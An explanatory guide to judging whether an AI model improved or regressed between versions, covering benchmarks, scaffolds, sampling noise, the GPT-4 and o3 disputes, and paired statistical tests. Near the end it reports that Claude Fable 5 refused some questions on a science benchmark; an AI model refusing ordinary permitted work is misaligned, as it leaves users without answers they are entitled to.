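# How to Tell Whether an AI Model Improved or Got Worse Between Versions

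## What a score measures and what can change between two versions

Comparing versions of an AI model means finding out whether a newer release does something better or worse than an older one, or whether a product has changed since last month. A version is one release of a model, or one state of a product built on it. Most of the models compared are large language models, which produce text and computer code one small piece at a time. Developers replace them quickly: the *Changelog* that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, keeps for programmers lists new general-purpose models on five dates between July and October 2026.

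Most claims that a new version of a model is better or worse rest on a score. Suppose a developer announces that its older model solved 70% of a coding test and its new model solved 73%. The test has 500 tasks, so the older model solved 350 and the new one 365. Whether that difference makes the new model a better programmer depends on how the two scores were produced. Consistent practices for running such tests "are only beginning to emerge", according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

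### Benchmarks

A model's score usually comes from a benchmark. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) defines a benchmark as a combination of test data and a metric that represents a task or set of abilities and that a research community has adopted as a shared way to compare methods. The test data consist of items, each a single question or task. The metric summarizes successes and failures on these items as one number. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) restates the definition and adds that the test data must be separate from the training data. This condition fails when the training data include test items or their answers, which is called contamination.

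SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, consists of 500 problems that programmers reported in public Python projects. A model's score is the share of those problems it fixed under certain conditions. Readers can only infer from that score whether the model would do as well on other people's software or in another programming language.

### One item, from prompt to score

One item in the fictional test is a report that a calendar library gives the wrong weekday for some dates in leap years. The item also includes a copy of the library's code and a set of automatic checks that the model does not see. The tester has to decide how to word the request, query the model and score the response. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a network of public AI institutes in nine countries and the European Union, calls the set of such procedures the evaluation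 protocol.

The tester's software first puts the fault report into a template that tells the model what to do and how to format its answer. Even simple tests have no standard wording for this. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, looked at four software packages that include GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with 198 questions. Each package used a different template, though two of the templates differed only in an instruction to think step by step.

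A model can rarely repair a library in one reply. It has to open files, try a change and run the code, and it does this through a scaffold, which is the software that runs a model as an agent, including its prompts, tools, memory handling and limits. Some writers call it a harness. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, is a scaffold. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that a test of an agent tests the scaffold and the model together. The 70% and the 73% are therefore each the score of a model with its scaffold, and changing the scaffold alone can change the score.

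The tester also chooses a reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model thinks before it answers. OpenAI lists seven levels, from "none" to "max", though not every model accepts all of them. In coding work, according to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, the setting also affects how many files the model reads, how much it verifies, and how far it continues with a task before checking in with the user.

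The scaffold then sends the request to a provider's servers. The provider may be the developer or another company that hosts the model. Those servers hold the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model itself, but the tester usually sees only a name for the model. A snapshot is a name, traditionally with a date in it, that the provider intends to keep on the same model. An alias is a name that the provider can point at newer models. For example, OpenAI moved its "chat-latest" alias to a new snapshot on 7 October 2026.

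The format of a model's name does not reliably show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* lists "claude-sonnet-4-5" as an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that model, while "claude-sonnet-4-6", also undated, is a snapshot. Anthropic keeps a snapshot's weights constant, but the software that routes requests, screens them for safety and generates the answer can change, which occasionally shifts the model's behaviour slightly.

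### Why the same prompt gives different answers

The model's weights give a probability for every candidate for the next token (a word or part of a word), and the server draws one of them, a process called sampling. The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely candidates. A token with probability *p* at temperature 1 has, at temperature *T*, a probability proportional to *p* raised to the power 1/*T*. For example, if three candidates have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at temperature 1, these become about 78%, 20% and 2% at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0, the server always picks the first candidate.

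A different token early in a run can lead an agent to a different file and a different fix, so the calendar item may pass in one run and fail in the next even though nobody has changed anything.

A model's output can vary between runs of the same prompt even at temperature 0, which should in theory prevent it. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Horace He gave an open model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

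The cause is that computers round when they add, so the order in which they add numbers slightly affects the sum. In exact arithmetic, 0.1 + 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ is 0.1 in any order, but a computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ first loses the 0.1 in rounding and returns 0. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of addition. How busy the server is can therefore change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. When He used code that kept the order the same for every batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. Outside testers rarely have that kind of control, and they cannot even choose the temperature for some models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

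### The grader and the average

After the model finishes, a grader scores its answer. The grader can be an answer key, a test suite, a person or an AI judge. The calendar item uses a test suite and follows the same rule as SWE-bench Verified, where a repair succeeds only if it makes the failing tests pass and breaks none of the others.

Anthropic describes automatic checks as fast and reproducible but brittle when a valid answer arrives in an unexpected form, and AI judges as flexible but variable from run to run. A brittle check can badly distort a score. Epoch AI recorded an average of 15% for the model Yi-34B-Chat over 16 runs of GPQA-Diamond, a science test on which blind guessing among four options would give 25%. The score was that low because the grader gave no points for answers in the wrong format. If a later version had learned only to follow the format, its score would have risen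 a lot even though it was no better at science.

The last step, averaging the results, also involves choices. Because answers vary, careful testers run each item several times. They may then report how often a single attempt succeeds, how often at least one of several does, or how often all of them do. An agent that succeeds in 75% of single attempts has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts and about a 42% chance of succeeding in all three.

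A score also depends on which items are averaged. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure trouble. In the fictional test, the older model solved 350 of 500 tasks, or 70%. If 23 of the tasks it failed had been left out, the same 350 solved tasks would have given it a score of 73%.

### What could explain three points

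A reader who knows only that the score rose from 70% to 73% has to reckon with all of these:

- The newer version improved at something other than programming that the test also rewards, such as following instructions about format.
- The rise is chance. Epoch AI saw the score of one model on GPQA-Diamond vary within a range of about 74% to 80% even with the same implementation. A test of 500 items is steadier than one of 198, and comparing the versions item by item helps further, but three points is not obviously outside the noise.
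- The prompt, the scaffold or the reasoning effort differed.
- The service behind the model's name differed. Perhaps a fault on the servers held the older score down.
- Somebody repaired faulty items, dropped some or changed the grader between the two runs.
- The newer model's training data contained some of the items or their answers.
- The developer ran both tests, and chose which test, which settings and which result to publish.
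- The newer version is better at repairing software.

Several of these can be true at once, and they can move the score in opposite directions. For example, a real gain of six points would show up as three if the tester ran the new version at a lower effort that reduced its score by three. Equal scores therefore don't prove that nothing changed.

### Three kinds of comparison

How many of these explanations could apply depends on what someone is comparing. In everyday talk, people say a model is "getting better" or "getting worse" without distinguishing between three different cases.

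One kind of comparison is between two named releases, such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5. The weights differ by design, and the aim is to attribute a difference in scores to them, so the test items and grading have to be the same for both. NAAIMES treats this as a fixed rule for scoring criteria and graders, but lets the prompts and settings depend on the goal. To learn what happens when a company swaps one model for the other in its existing software, testers should keep the prompts unchanged. To learn the most that each model can do, they should give each the prompt that suits it, since a model's score is a poor measure of its abilities when the prompt works badly with it.

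Default settings can change between versions. Anthropic's *Effort* lists the default effort as high for Opus 5 and medium for Opus 5.5, so a tester who sets nothing runs the newer model one level lower. Choosing the same level for both versions does not fully solve the problem, because Anthropic calibrated the levels of Claude Sonnet 5.5 differently from those of Sonnet 5, and the same level produces a different amount of thinking. A tester has to decide whether to compare the models at the same level, at the same cost or each at its best, and report that choice.

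A complaint that a model is worse than it was last month compares one named model at two dates. The tester needs to hold constant everything on the user's side, including items, prompts, scaffold, effort and grader, so that any remaining difference comes from chance or something the provider did. If the name refers to a snapshot and the provider has kept its promise not to change it, the weights are the same on both dates, and new training data cannot explain the difference. If the name is an alias, it may have pointed to a different release on each date. In both cases, the provider can change the system around the weights. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a fault in the way images reached the two models. Their names stayed the same, and OpenAI advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations.

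Another practical difficulty with this kind of comparison, which mostly doesn't affect the others, is that nobody can go back and take the earlier measurement. Unless someone ran the test at the first date and kept the answers and settings, people can only compare the new results with what they remember.

The remaining case is a long series of releases, where the question is how fast models are improving. Anthropic gives the example of SWE-bench Verified, on which language models went from 40% to more than 80% in one year. Comparing a whole series requires a scale that keeps its meaning throughout, which is hard for a single test to provide. As scores approach the maximum, the test stops separating versions, a condition called saturation, and testers turn to harder ones. Epoch AI added a harder set of mathematics problems to its programme when models had nearly saturated an earlier set, MATH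 Level 5. To connect the old scores to the new, a tester needs either items that appear in both tests or models that have taken both.

Scaffolds also improve over time, so a chart of the best published scores mixes progress in the weights with progress in the software around them. Separating the two requires rerunning the old models in the same scaffold as the new ones, which is possible only while someone still offers them. Anthropic, for example, gives each model name its own retirement schedule.

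## Saying exactly which property changed: the disputes over GPT-4 and o3

Two people can read the same answers from a model and disagree about whether it got worse because they mean different things by "worse", and more data will not settle that disagreement. Such disputes arose over GPT-4 in 2023 and OpenAI's o3 in 2025. Both times, researchers had published real differences between versions, but people who repeated the findings often left out what the numbers measured.

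### Capability and behaviour

A capability is something a model can do with a suitable prompt, while behaviour is what it does with a given prompt. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) point out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that a model with a capability may or may not display it in response to a particular prompt. Yi-34B-Chat scored 15% on a science test because its answers were in the wrong format, so the score described its behaviour but didn't show whether it was capable of answering correctly.

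A model has a capability if it reliably succeeds with some prompt. It may fail with one prompt and still succeed with another, so a tester who thinks a capability has disappeared has to try several.

Narayanan and Kapoor expected a model's capabilities to stay largely the same when its developer updates it. In their account, a model acquires its capabilities in pre-training, which takes months and which the developer never repeats. Fine-tuning, a cheaper stage that developers repeat regularly, then shapes its behaviour. Their expectation was reasonable for GPT-4 but is less reliable for later models. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) attributes the reasoning abilities of these models to large-scale reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good results.

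### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

By the summer of 2023, many users were convinced that GPT-4 had got worse, and some suspected OpenAI of saving on computing costs, which the company denied. In July, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) seemed to confirm the decline. It compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on 500 questions about prime numbers, 100 sensitive questions, 50 easy programming problems and 467 visual puzzles. Both models improved by about 2% on the puzzles. On the prime number questions, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%.

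Each question asked whether a number such as 17077 is prime and told the model to think step by step before answering yes or no. GPT-4's March snapshot wrote 821 characters on average, while the June snapshot wrote about four, usually just "No".

All 500 numbers were prime, so "Yes" was always the right answer. A program with no mathematical ability would score 100% on this test if it always printed "Yes" and 0% if it always printed "No". With 500 composite (non-prime) numbers added, it would score 50% either way. Narayanan and Kapoor tested the snapshots on 500 composites and found that GPT-4 behaved nearly like these programs, almost always answering "prime" in March and "composite" in June. They concluded that all four snapshots were "equally awful" and that only the default guess had changed.

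In a revised paper, Chen and colleagues added 500 composites of their own. GPT-4's accuracy on the balanced set fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. The June snapshot called almost 99% of the numbers composite, so it was right on 99.8% of the composites but only 2.4% of the primes. If the March snapshot was again right on 97.6% of the primes, it must have been right on about 70% of the composites, because the two rates average 84%.

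These rates can be used to calculate the accuracy on a different mix of primes and composites. If a share *q* of the numbers is prime, the accuracy is *q* × (accuracy on primes) + (1 − *q*) × (accuracy on composites). About 11% of the whole numbers in the study's range, 1,000 to 20,000, are prime.

| Numbers in the test | GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-4, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Primes only | 97.6% | 2.4% |
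| Half primes, half composites | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Composites only | about 70% | 99.8% |
| Random numbers from 1,000 to 20,000 | about 73% | about 89% |

On random numbers, the June snapshot scores 16 points higher, though a program that always prints "No" would score just as well. The two snapshots tie when about 24% of the numbers are prime. A claim such as "GPT-4 got worse at recognising primes" is therefore neither true nor false until someone specifies what share of the test numbers are prime.

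The results on the balanced set don't fully support Narayanan and Kapoor either. If only the default guess had changed, both snapshots would have scored about 50%, but the March snapshot scored 84%. The choice of composites probably explains this. Narayanan and Kapoor used products of two primes and excluded numbers with a factor below 30, to prevent shortcuts such as checking the last digit. Chen and colleagues sampled at random from all composites in the range, of which more than half are even and about 95% have a factor below 30. When asked about 16450, the March snapshot answered that the number is even and therefore not prime. With this prompt, it could tell many easy composites from primes, while the June snapshot answered "No" to nearly everything and did not distinguish them.

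The two teams also disagreed about whether the steps the March snapshot wrote out were real reasoning. For 19997, it listed every prime up to 139 as a possible divisor and then stated that none divides it. Narayanan and Kapoor saw no sign that it had carried out the divisions. Chen and colleagues inspected eight replies chosen at random and judged the logic mostly sound, with seven correct conclusions and some arithmetic errors. In one error, the model wrote that 4323 divided by 3 leaves a remainder, when the result is exactly 1441.

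Another task in the revised paper shows more about what changed, because its answer is a count rather than yes or no. Chen and colleagues asked how many "happy" numbers lie in a short interval, with and without the instruction to think step by step. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits ends at 1. For example, 13 gives 1 + 9 = 10, and 10 gives 1 + 0 = 1.

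| Prompt | GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-4, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 27.0% | 32.0% |
| Think step by step | 83.6% | 35.2% |

Without the instruction, the June snapshot was slightly ahead. With it, the March snapshot wrote out its working in replies of over 2,000 characters, while the June snapshot wrote ten characters and nearly always gave 0 or 1 as the count. Most of the drop therefore came from the June snapshot not following the instruction, which is a large change in behaviour. Two prompts are too few to show that the June snapshot had lost the capability.

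### Correct code that would not run

GPT-4's score on the programming problems fell from 52% to 10%, or from 26 solved problems to 5. Chen and colleagues had asked for "the code only" and sent each reply unedited to LeetCode, a website that runs programs against tests. The June snapshot put three backquotes and the word "python" before its code and three more backquotes after it. Chat windows use these marks to format code, but they are a syntax error in Python.

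Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the test had penalized the newer snapshot for adding text meant to be more helpful. In the revised paper, Chen and colleagues removed the extra text and resubmitted the code. The March result stayed at 52%, and the June result rose to 70%, or 35 problems. GPT-4 had become better at writing correct programs but worse at returning output that could run without editing.

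Chen and colleagues still regarded the formatting as a problem, and it was one for anyone whose software passed GPT-4's replies straight to a Python interpreter. An update that changes formatting can also fix software. Chen and colleagues ran both snapshots in an agent, built with the LangChain software framework, that searches Wikipedia to answer questions drawing on several sources. GPT-4's share of exactly right answers rose from 1.2% with the March snapshot to 37.8% with the later one. In at least one case, the March snapshot had found the right answer but gave it in a format the agent could not read.

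Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that a change in behaviour can hurt users as much as a lost capability, because people build working methods around the way a model responds. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, described how developers come to trust a behaviour, it changes without their knowledge, and the application they built on it starts to malfunction. James Zou, who co-wrote the study, told the magazine that it is very difficult to say in general whether GPT-4 is getting better or worse.

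So the study supports the claim that an update changed GPT-4's behaviour enough to break software, but not that GPT-4 became less capable. Its programming results suggest that GPT-4 improved at programming.

### Did o3 hallucinate more than o1?

A model hallucinates when it confidently gives an answer that isn't true. In April 2025 OpenAI released two reasoning models, o3 and the smaller o4-mini. On PersonQA, a set of questions about people, OpenAI reported a hallucination rate of 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini, compared with 16% for the earlier o1. News reports such as Techzine's *New OpenAI models hallucinate more often than their predecessors* concluded that o3 hallucinated about twice as often as o1.

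In the same table, o3 also had the highest share of correct answers, at 59%, compared with 47% for o1 and 36% for o4-mini. OpenAI explained that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", so it makes more true claims and more false ones, and added that the cause needed more research.

A model can answer a question correctly, answer it wrongly or decline to answer. OpenAI's system card does not give the denominator of its hallucination rate. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), which OpenAI published later, gives o4-mini's full results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions: 24% right, 75% wrong and 1% unanswered. OpenAI reports that 75% elsewhere as the hallucination rate, so the denominator there is all questions. If PersonQA works the same way, the rest of its results can be calculated by subtraction and division.

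| PersonQA | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, out of all questions | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| Wrong, out of all questions | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| Unanswered | 37% | 8% | 16% |
| Wrong, out of questions attempted | 25% | 36% | 57% |
| Wrong, out of questions not answered correctly | 30% | 80% | 75% |
| Right minus wrong, in points | 31 | 26 | −12 |

o3's hallucination rate was 2.1 times o1's as a share of all questions, 1.4 times as a share of the questions each model attempted, and 2.7 times as a share of the questions each model did not get right. o3 was worse than o4-mini on that last measure but better on every other measure that counts right or wrong answers.

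The right denominator depends on the use. Someone who asks a model many questions and believes every answer should look at wrong answers as a share of all questions. Someone deciding whether to trust a single answer should look at wrong answers as a share of the questions the model attempted. Wrong answers as a share of the questions it didn't answer correctly show how often the model makes something up when it doesn't know.

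Out of every 100 questions, o3 attempted 29 more than o1, and got 12 more right and 17 more wrong. These totals are consistent with o3 being just as reliable as o1 on the questions o1 attempts and also guessing at harder ones, or with o3 making new mistakes on easy questions. Telling which is true would require the results for each question. For a user choosing between the two, o1 is better if a wrong answer does more than about 0.7 times (12/17) as much harm as a right answer does good.

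PersonQA results also deserve some caution. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) noted that the test is internal to OpenAI, found no further details of it, and doubted that the result merited dozens of headlines. The gap was much smaller on SimpleQA, where the rate of wrong answers was 44% for o1 and 51% for o3. The o1 baseline had also changed. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, it reported that o1 got 55% of PersonQA right, with a hallucination rate of 0.20, according to DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big*. By April these figures were 47% and 0.16. OpenAI notes that its comparison values come from the latest versions of its live models, so they may differ from those it published at launch.

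### What later models and tests showed

GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model newer than o1, got 78% of PersonQA right with a hallucination rate of 0.19. So the claim that newer models hallucinate more was already false as a general rule when the headlines about o3 appeared.

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), gpt-5-thinking made fewer factual errors than its predecessor, o3, but the size of the improvement depended on the measure. On prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing available, an AI judge found errors in 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's factual claims and 12.7% of o3's, a reduction of 65%. The share of responses with at least one major error fell from 22.0% to 4.8%, a reduction of 78%. On SimpleQA without web access, the share of wrong answers fell from 46% to 40%, a reduction of only 13%.

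All three figures are improvements, but a headline could truthfully report a reduction of 13%, 65% or 78%. A per-response rate also depends on how much a model writes, since longer answers have more room for errors. Length probably explains little here, because OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* shows 7.2 correct claims per response for gpt-5-thinking and 7.7 for o3. The SimpleQA baseline had also changed again. In April, o3 had got 51% of the questions wrong, and gpt-5-thinking's gain would have looked almost twice as large against that figure.

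Longer answers can even reverse a ranking. On PersonQA, o4-mini did worse than o3. OpenAI also tested its models on requests for detailed explanations and biographies, using o3 to extract the factual claims and check them on the web. When the models could browse, o4-mini had a lower error rate than o3 on all three sets of prompts. OpenAI's chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* gives rates of 3.1%, 4.1% and 5.1% for o4-mini, and 4.5%, 5.1% and 5.7% for o3. Web access also makes a large difference by itself. With browsing, o3's error rate on biographies was 5.7%, compared with 24.2% without it in OpenAI's companion chart.

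In November 2025, Artificial Analysis, an independent model-testing company, launched a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. At launch, even the best models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). In April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 33. GPT-5.5 had the most correct answers, 57%, but came third with a score of 20, which implies that it got about 37% of the questions wrong. By September, GPT-6 Astra led with 44.

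In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the new edition, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with a score of 67. It answered 79% of the questions correctly, which implies that it answered about 12% wrongly. The pattern people saw in o3 therefore did not persist among leading models.

Artificial Analysis defines "hallucination rate" as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined. By this definition, Fable 5.2's rate is more than half, although it answers only about one question in eight wrongly. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate in September, at 1%. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0% but would be useless. Readers therefore can't compare a hallucination rate from Artificial Analysis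 with one from OpenAI.

Refusals can also change the result of an ability test. When the testing company Vals AI ran Claude Fable 5 on GPQA-Diamond, the science test, it had an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer any question that Fable 5 refused. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that this produced a score of 93.18%, the second-best on the test, but that counting refusals as failures lowers the score to 55.56%, or 94th place. The higher score measures the two models combined, and the lower one depends on Fable 5's willingness to answer as well as its scientific ability.

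### A template for the claim

A claim that a model changed is specific enough to check when it includes the two versions compared, the property measured, the tasks and conditions used to measure it, and the result for each version.

- Versions: snapshots, where they exist. For a live model, the date of the test as well.
- Property: what counts as a success or an error, and out of what total. It should also be clear whether the claim is about capability or behaviour.
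- Population of tasks: which tasks the test stands for, and in what mix.
- Conditions: the prompt, the scaffold, the tools, the reasoning effort and the treatment of unanswered questions.
- Size of the change: both values, not only the ratio between them, and how much of the difference could be chance.

Two precise claims about how GPT-4 changed between its March and June 2023 snapshots are both true, but neither establishes whether the model got worse overall. The first is that its accuracy at judging whether a number is prime fell from 84.0% to 51.1% on a test of 500 primes and 500 random composites from 1,000 to 20,000, with a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning and a temperature of 0.1. The second is that the share of 50 easy LeetCode problems it solved rose from 52% to 70% when any text around the code was removed from both snapshots' answers.

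To turn the prime-number result into a claim about capability, a tester would have to try a range of prompts on each snapshot and report the best result for each. In OpenAI's April 2025 tests, o3 answered 33% of PersonQA questions wrongly and 59% correctly, compared with 16% and 47% for o1. The o3 claim is harder to complete because OpenAI has not released the questions, so outsiders cannot say which other questions about people the result should apply to.

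## Testing whether a difference is larger than chance

In the fictional coding test, the old version solved 350 of 500 tasks and the new one solved 365. If the tester reran the test or used 500 other tasks of the same kind, both scores would shift a little even though neither model had changed. Statistical methods can estimate how large these chance shifts usually are. They can't show whether the test measures programming ability or whether both versions ran under the same conditions, so the calculations below assume the conditions were the same.

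### Standard errors and confidence intervals

A standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the value it estimates. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a test's items as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population of items that could equally well have been used. The score then estimates the model's average over that population. This is an idealisation, because benchmark builders rarely choose items at random. No formula can correct for unrepresentative items.

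When each item is scored right or wrong, a score of *p* on *n* items has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For the old version this is √(0.7 × 0.3/500), or about 2.0 percentage points, and it is about the same for the new version.

A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it. The old version's interval is 66% to 74%, and the new version's is 69% to 77%. If many testers each drew their own 500 tasks and calculated an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.

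When AI developers publish error bars, the bars almost always extend one standard error in each direction, according to *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*. Such a bar contains the true value only about 68% of the time, so readers should roughly double its length to get a 95% confidence interval.

### Data noise and prediction noise

Chance enters a score in two ways. Prediction noise is variation because a model answers the same item differently on different runs. Data noise is variation because the test holds these items and not other, equally suitable ones. The two add up, as Wang (2025) explains in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*:

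total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Variance is the square of the standard deviation, a measure of spread. If a model solves item *i* in a share *p*ᵢ of its attempts, the prediction variance is the average of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) over all items, and the data variance is the variance of *p*ᵢ between items. Dividing a variance by the number of items and taking the square root gives the standard error. Three imaginary models that all average 70% on the 500 tasks show how differently the total can split:

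| How the model reaches 70% | Data variance | Prediction variance | Standard error from reruns alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves 350 tasks every time and 150 never | 0.21 | 0 | 0 points |
| Solves 250 tasks every time and 250 in 40% of runs | 0.09 | 0.12 | 1.5 points |
| Solves every task in 70% of runs | 0 | 0.21 | 2.0 points |

All three models have a total variance of 0.21 and a full standard error of 2.0 points. But a tester who ran the first model ten times and reported only the spread of the ten scores would report no uncertainty.

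A claim about only the questions on the test has to allow only for prediction noise. Wang's examples are a driving test whose questions are all published and specific open problems in mathematics. A claim that one version is better at programming also covers tasks outside the test, so it has to allow for data noise as well. Suppose two models answer 100 true-or-false questions, each model gives the same answers every time, and one gets 50 right and the other 52. The second did better on those questions, but another 100 questions could easily reverse the order.

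### Comparing the versions item by item

The simplest way to compare two scores is to treat them as if each version had taken a different test. The standard error of the difference is then the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, or about 2.9 points here. The 95% interval for the gain runs from about −2.6 to +8.6 points.

This wastes information, because both versions attempted the same tasks. A paired comparison looks at each task separately:

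| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 305 | 45 | 350 |
| Old version wrong | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Total | 365 | 135 | 500 |

Each task gets a difference *d*: +1 if only the new version solved it, −1 if only the old one did, and 0 if they had the same result. The average of *d* is (60 − 45)/500, or 3 points. The paired standard error is √(Var(*d*)/*n*). With *b* tasks newly right and *c* newly wrong, this becomes

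√( [ (*b* + *c*)/*n* − ((*b* − *c*)/*n*)² ] / *n* ) = √( (0.21 − 0.0009)/500 ) ≈ 2.0 points

The 95% interval now runs from about −1 to +7 points. It is narrower because a hard task tends to be hard for both versions, and that shared difficulty cancels out when the tester subtracts one result from the other. In Miller's notation, the paired variance is Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B), where the covariance, Cov(A, B), measures how much the two versions tend to succeed and fail on the same items.

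McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar published in 1947, gives a yes-or-no decision from the same table. It uses only the 105 tasks on which the versions disagree. If the versions were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either one. The test statistic is (*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*) = 15²/105 ≈ 2.1, which is below 3.84, the threshold for significance at the usual 5% level. The *p*-value, the probability of a split at least this uneven between equally good versions, is about 0.14. An exact calculation gives 0.17.

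The tester may say that the new version solved 15 more of these 500 tasks in this run, that the best estimate of the gain on similar tasks is 3 points, and that the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 7. These results don't justify claiming that the new version is better at programming or that the two are equally good. A *p*-value of 0.14 also doesn't mean that the new version has an 86% probability of being better.

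The same scores of 70% and 73% would be stronger evidence of improvement if 25 tasks had been newly right and only 10 newly wrong. The interval would then run from about 0.7 to 5.3 points, and the exact *p*-value would be 0.02. Readers who see only the averages can't tell these cases apart, which is a good reason for developers to publish results for each item.

Pairing helps most when the versions are nearly identical. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) applies a one-sided McNemar's test to models modified to run faster or more cheaply. One such modification, quantization, stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. In one case it lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, by 0.79% over several benchmarks, and the test gave a *p*-value of about 0.00002. Kübler and colleagues calculate that when accuracy is around 50% and only 10% of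 items switch between correct and incorrect, an unpaired calculation overstates the standard error by a factor of about 2.2. Items on which two versions always agree take compute to run but provide no evidence of a decline, so they could drop almost half of one large benchmark, MMLU-Pro, and keep most of the items that change.

### Null tests and repeated runs

A null test compares a version with itself to measure how much results differ when nothing has changed. Suppose the tester runs the old version a second time and 84 of the 500 tasks have a different result. Then most of the 105 disagreements between the old and new versions would probably have appeared even if the version had not changed. A long list of tasks that "used to work" is therefore weak evidence of a decline unless clearly more tasks got worse than got better.

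The same model finds the same tasks hard on both runs, so a paired null test contains no data noise. It measures prediction noise alone, which here has a variance of 84/500, or 0.168. The paired variance between the two versions was 0.209. If the new version is about as variable as the old one, prediction noise accounts for 0.168 of that, and data noise for the remaining 0.041. Running each version *K* times and averaging the results for each task reduces only the prediction noise:

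standard error = √( (0.041 + 0.168/*K*)/500 )

With ten runs of each version, the standard error falls from 2.0 to 1.1 points. If the average gain were still 3 points, the interval would be 0.9 to 5.1, and the tester could claim an improvement on tasks of this kind. Even with unlimited runs, the standard error would not fall below 0.9 points, so reducing it further would take more tasks.

*Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) reports a null test in which 5.37% of results changed when the same setup ran twice. The rate for individual models ranged from 0% to 10.88%. Two runs couldn't show whether a temporary server fault had caused some of the changes, so a tester who suspects such faults needs several null runs at different times.

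Wang measured both kinds of noise for more than 100,000 pairs of models. In most tests, prediction noise was larger than the data noise that remained after pairing, so repeated runs helped a lot. HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, is an example. For two typical models that solve about half of the problems, the difference required for significance at the 5% level was:

| Method | Standard error of the difference | Difference required |
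|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged runs | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one run | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged runs | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Wang also offers a rule of thumb for readers who don't have the item results. With one run per item, the paired standard error of a difference is usually close to the standard error of a single score. In the fictional test, both are about 2.0 points. A reader who knows only that a model scored 70% on 500 items can therefore calculate √(0.7 × 0.3/500), double it, and treat any difference below about 4 points as possibly due to chance. The rule comes from tests of correctness and is too cautious for near-identical versions like those Kübler and colleagues studied.

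*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes a pilot study for deciding how many times to run each item. The tester runs 100 items ten times each and estimates the prediction variance and the data variance. Further runs add little once the prediction variance divided by *K*, the number of runs per item, is much smaller than the data variance.

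Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to remove prediction noise. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions on a true-or-false test. At temperature 0, the model always gives its likelier answer, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong. This removes the prediction noise but triples the data variance from 1/12 to 1/4. The average score can also change. If the chances are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the expected score rises from 67% to 75% although the model is the same. Wang found a similar shift between the two kinds of noise on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Data noise was larger at a temperature of 0.2 and prediction noise was larger at 0.8, while the total hardly differed.

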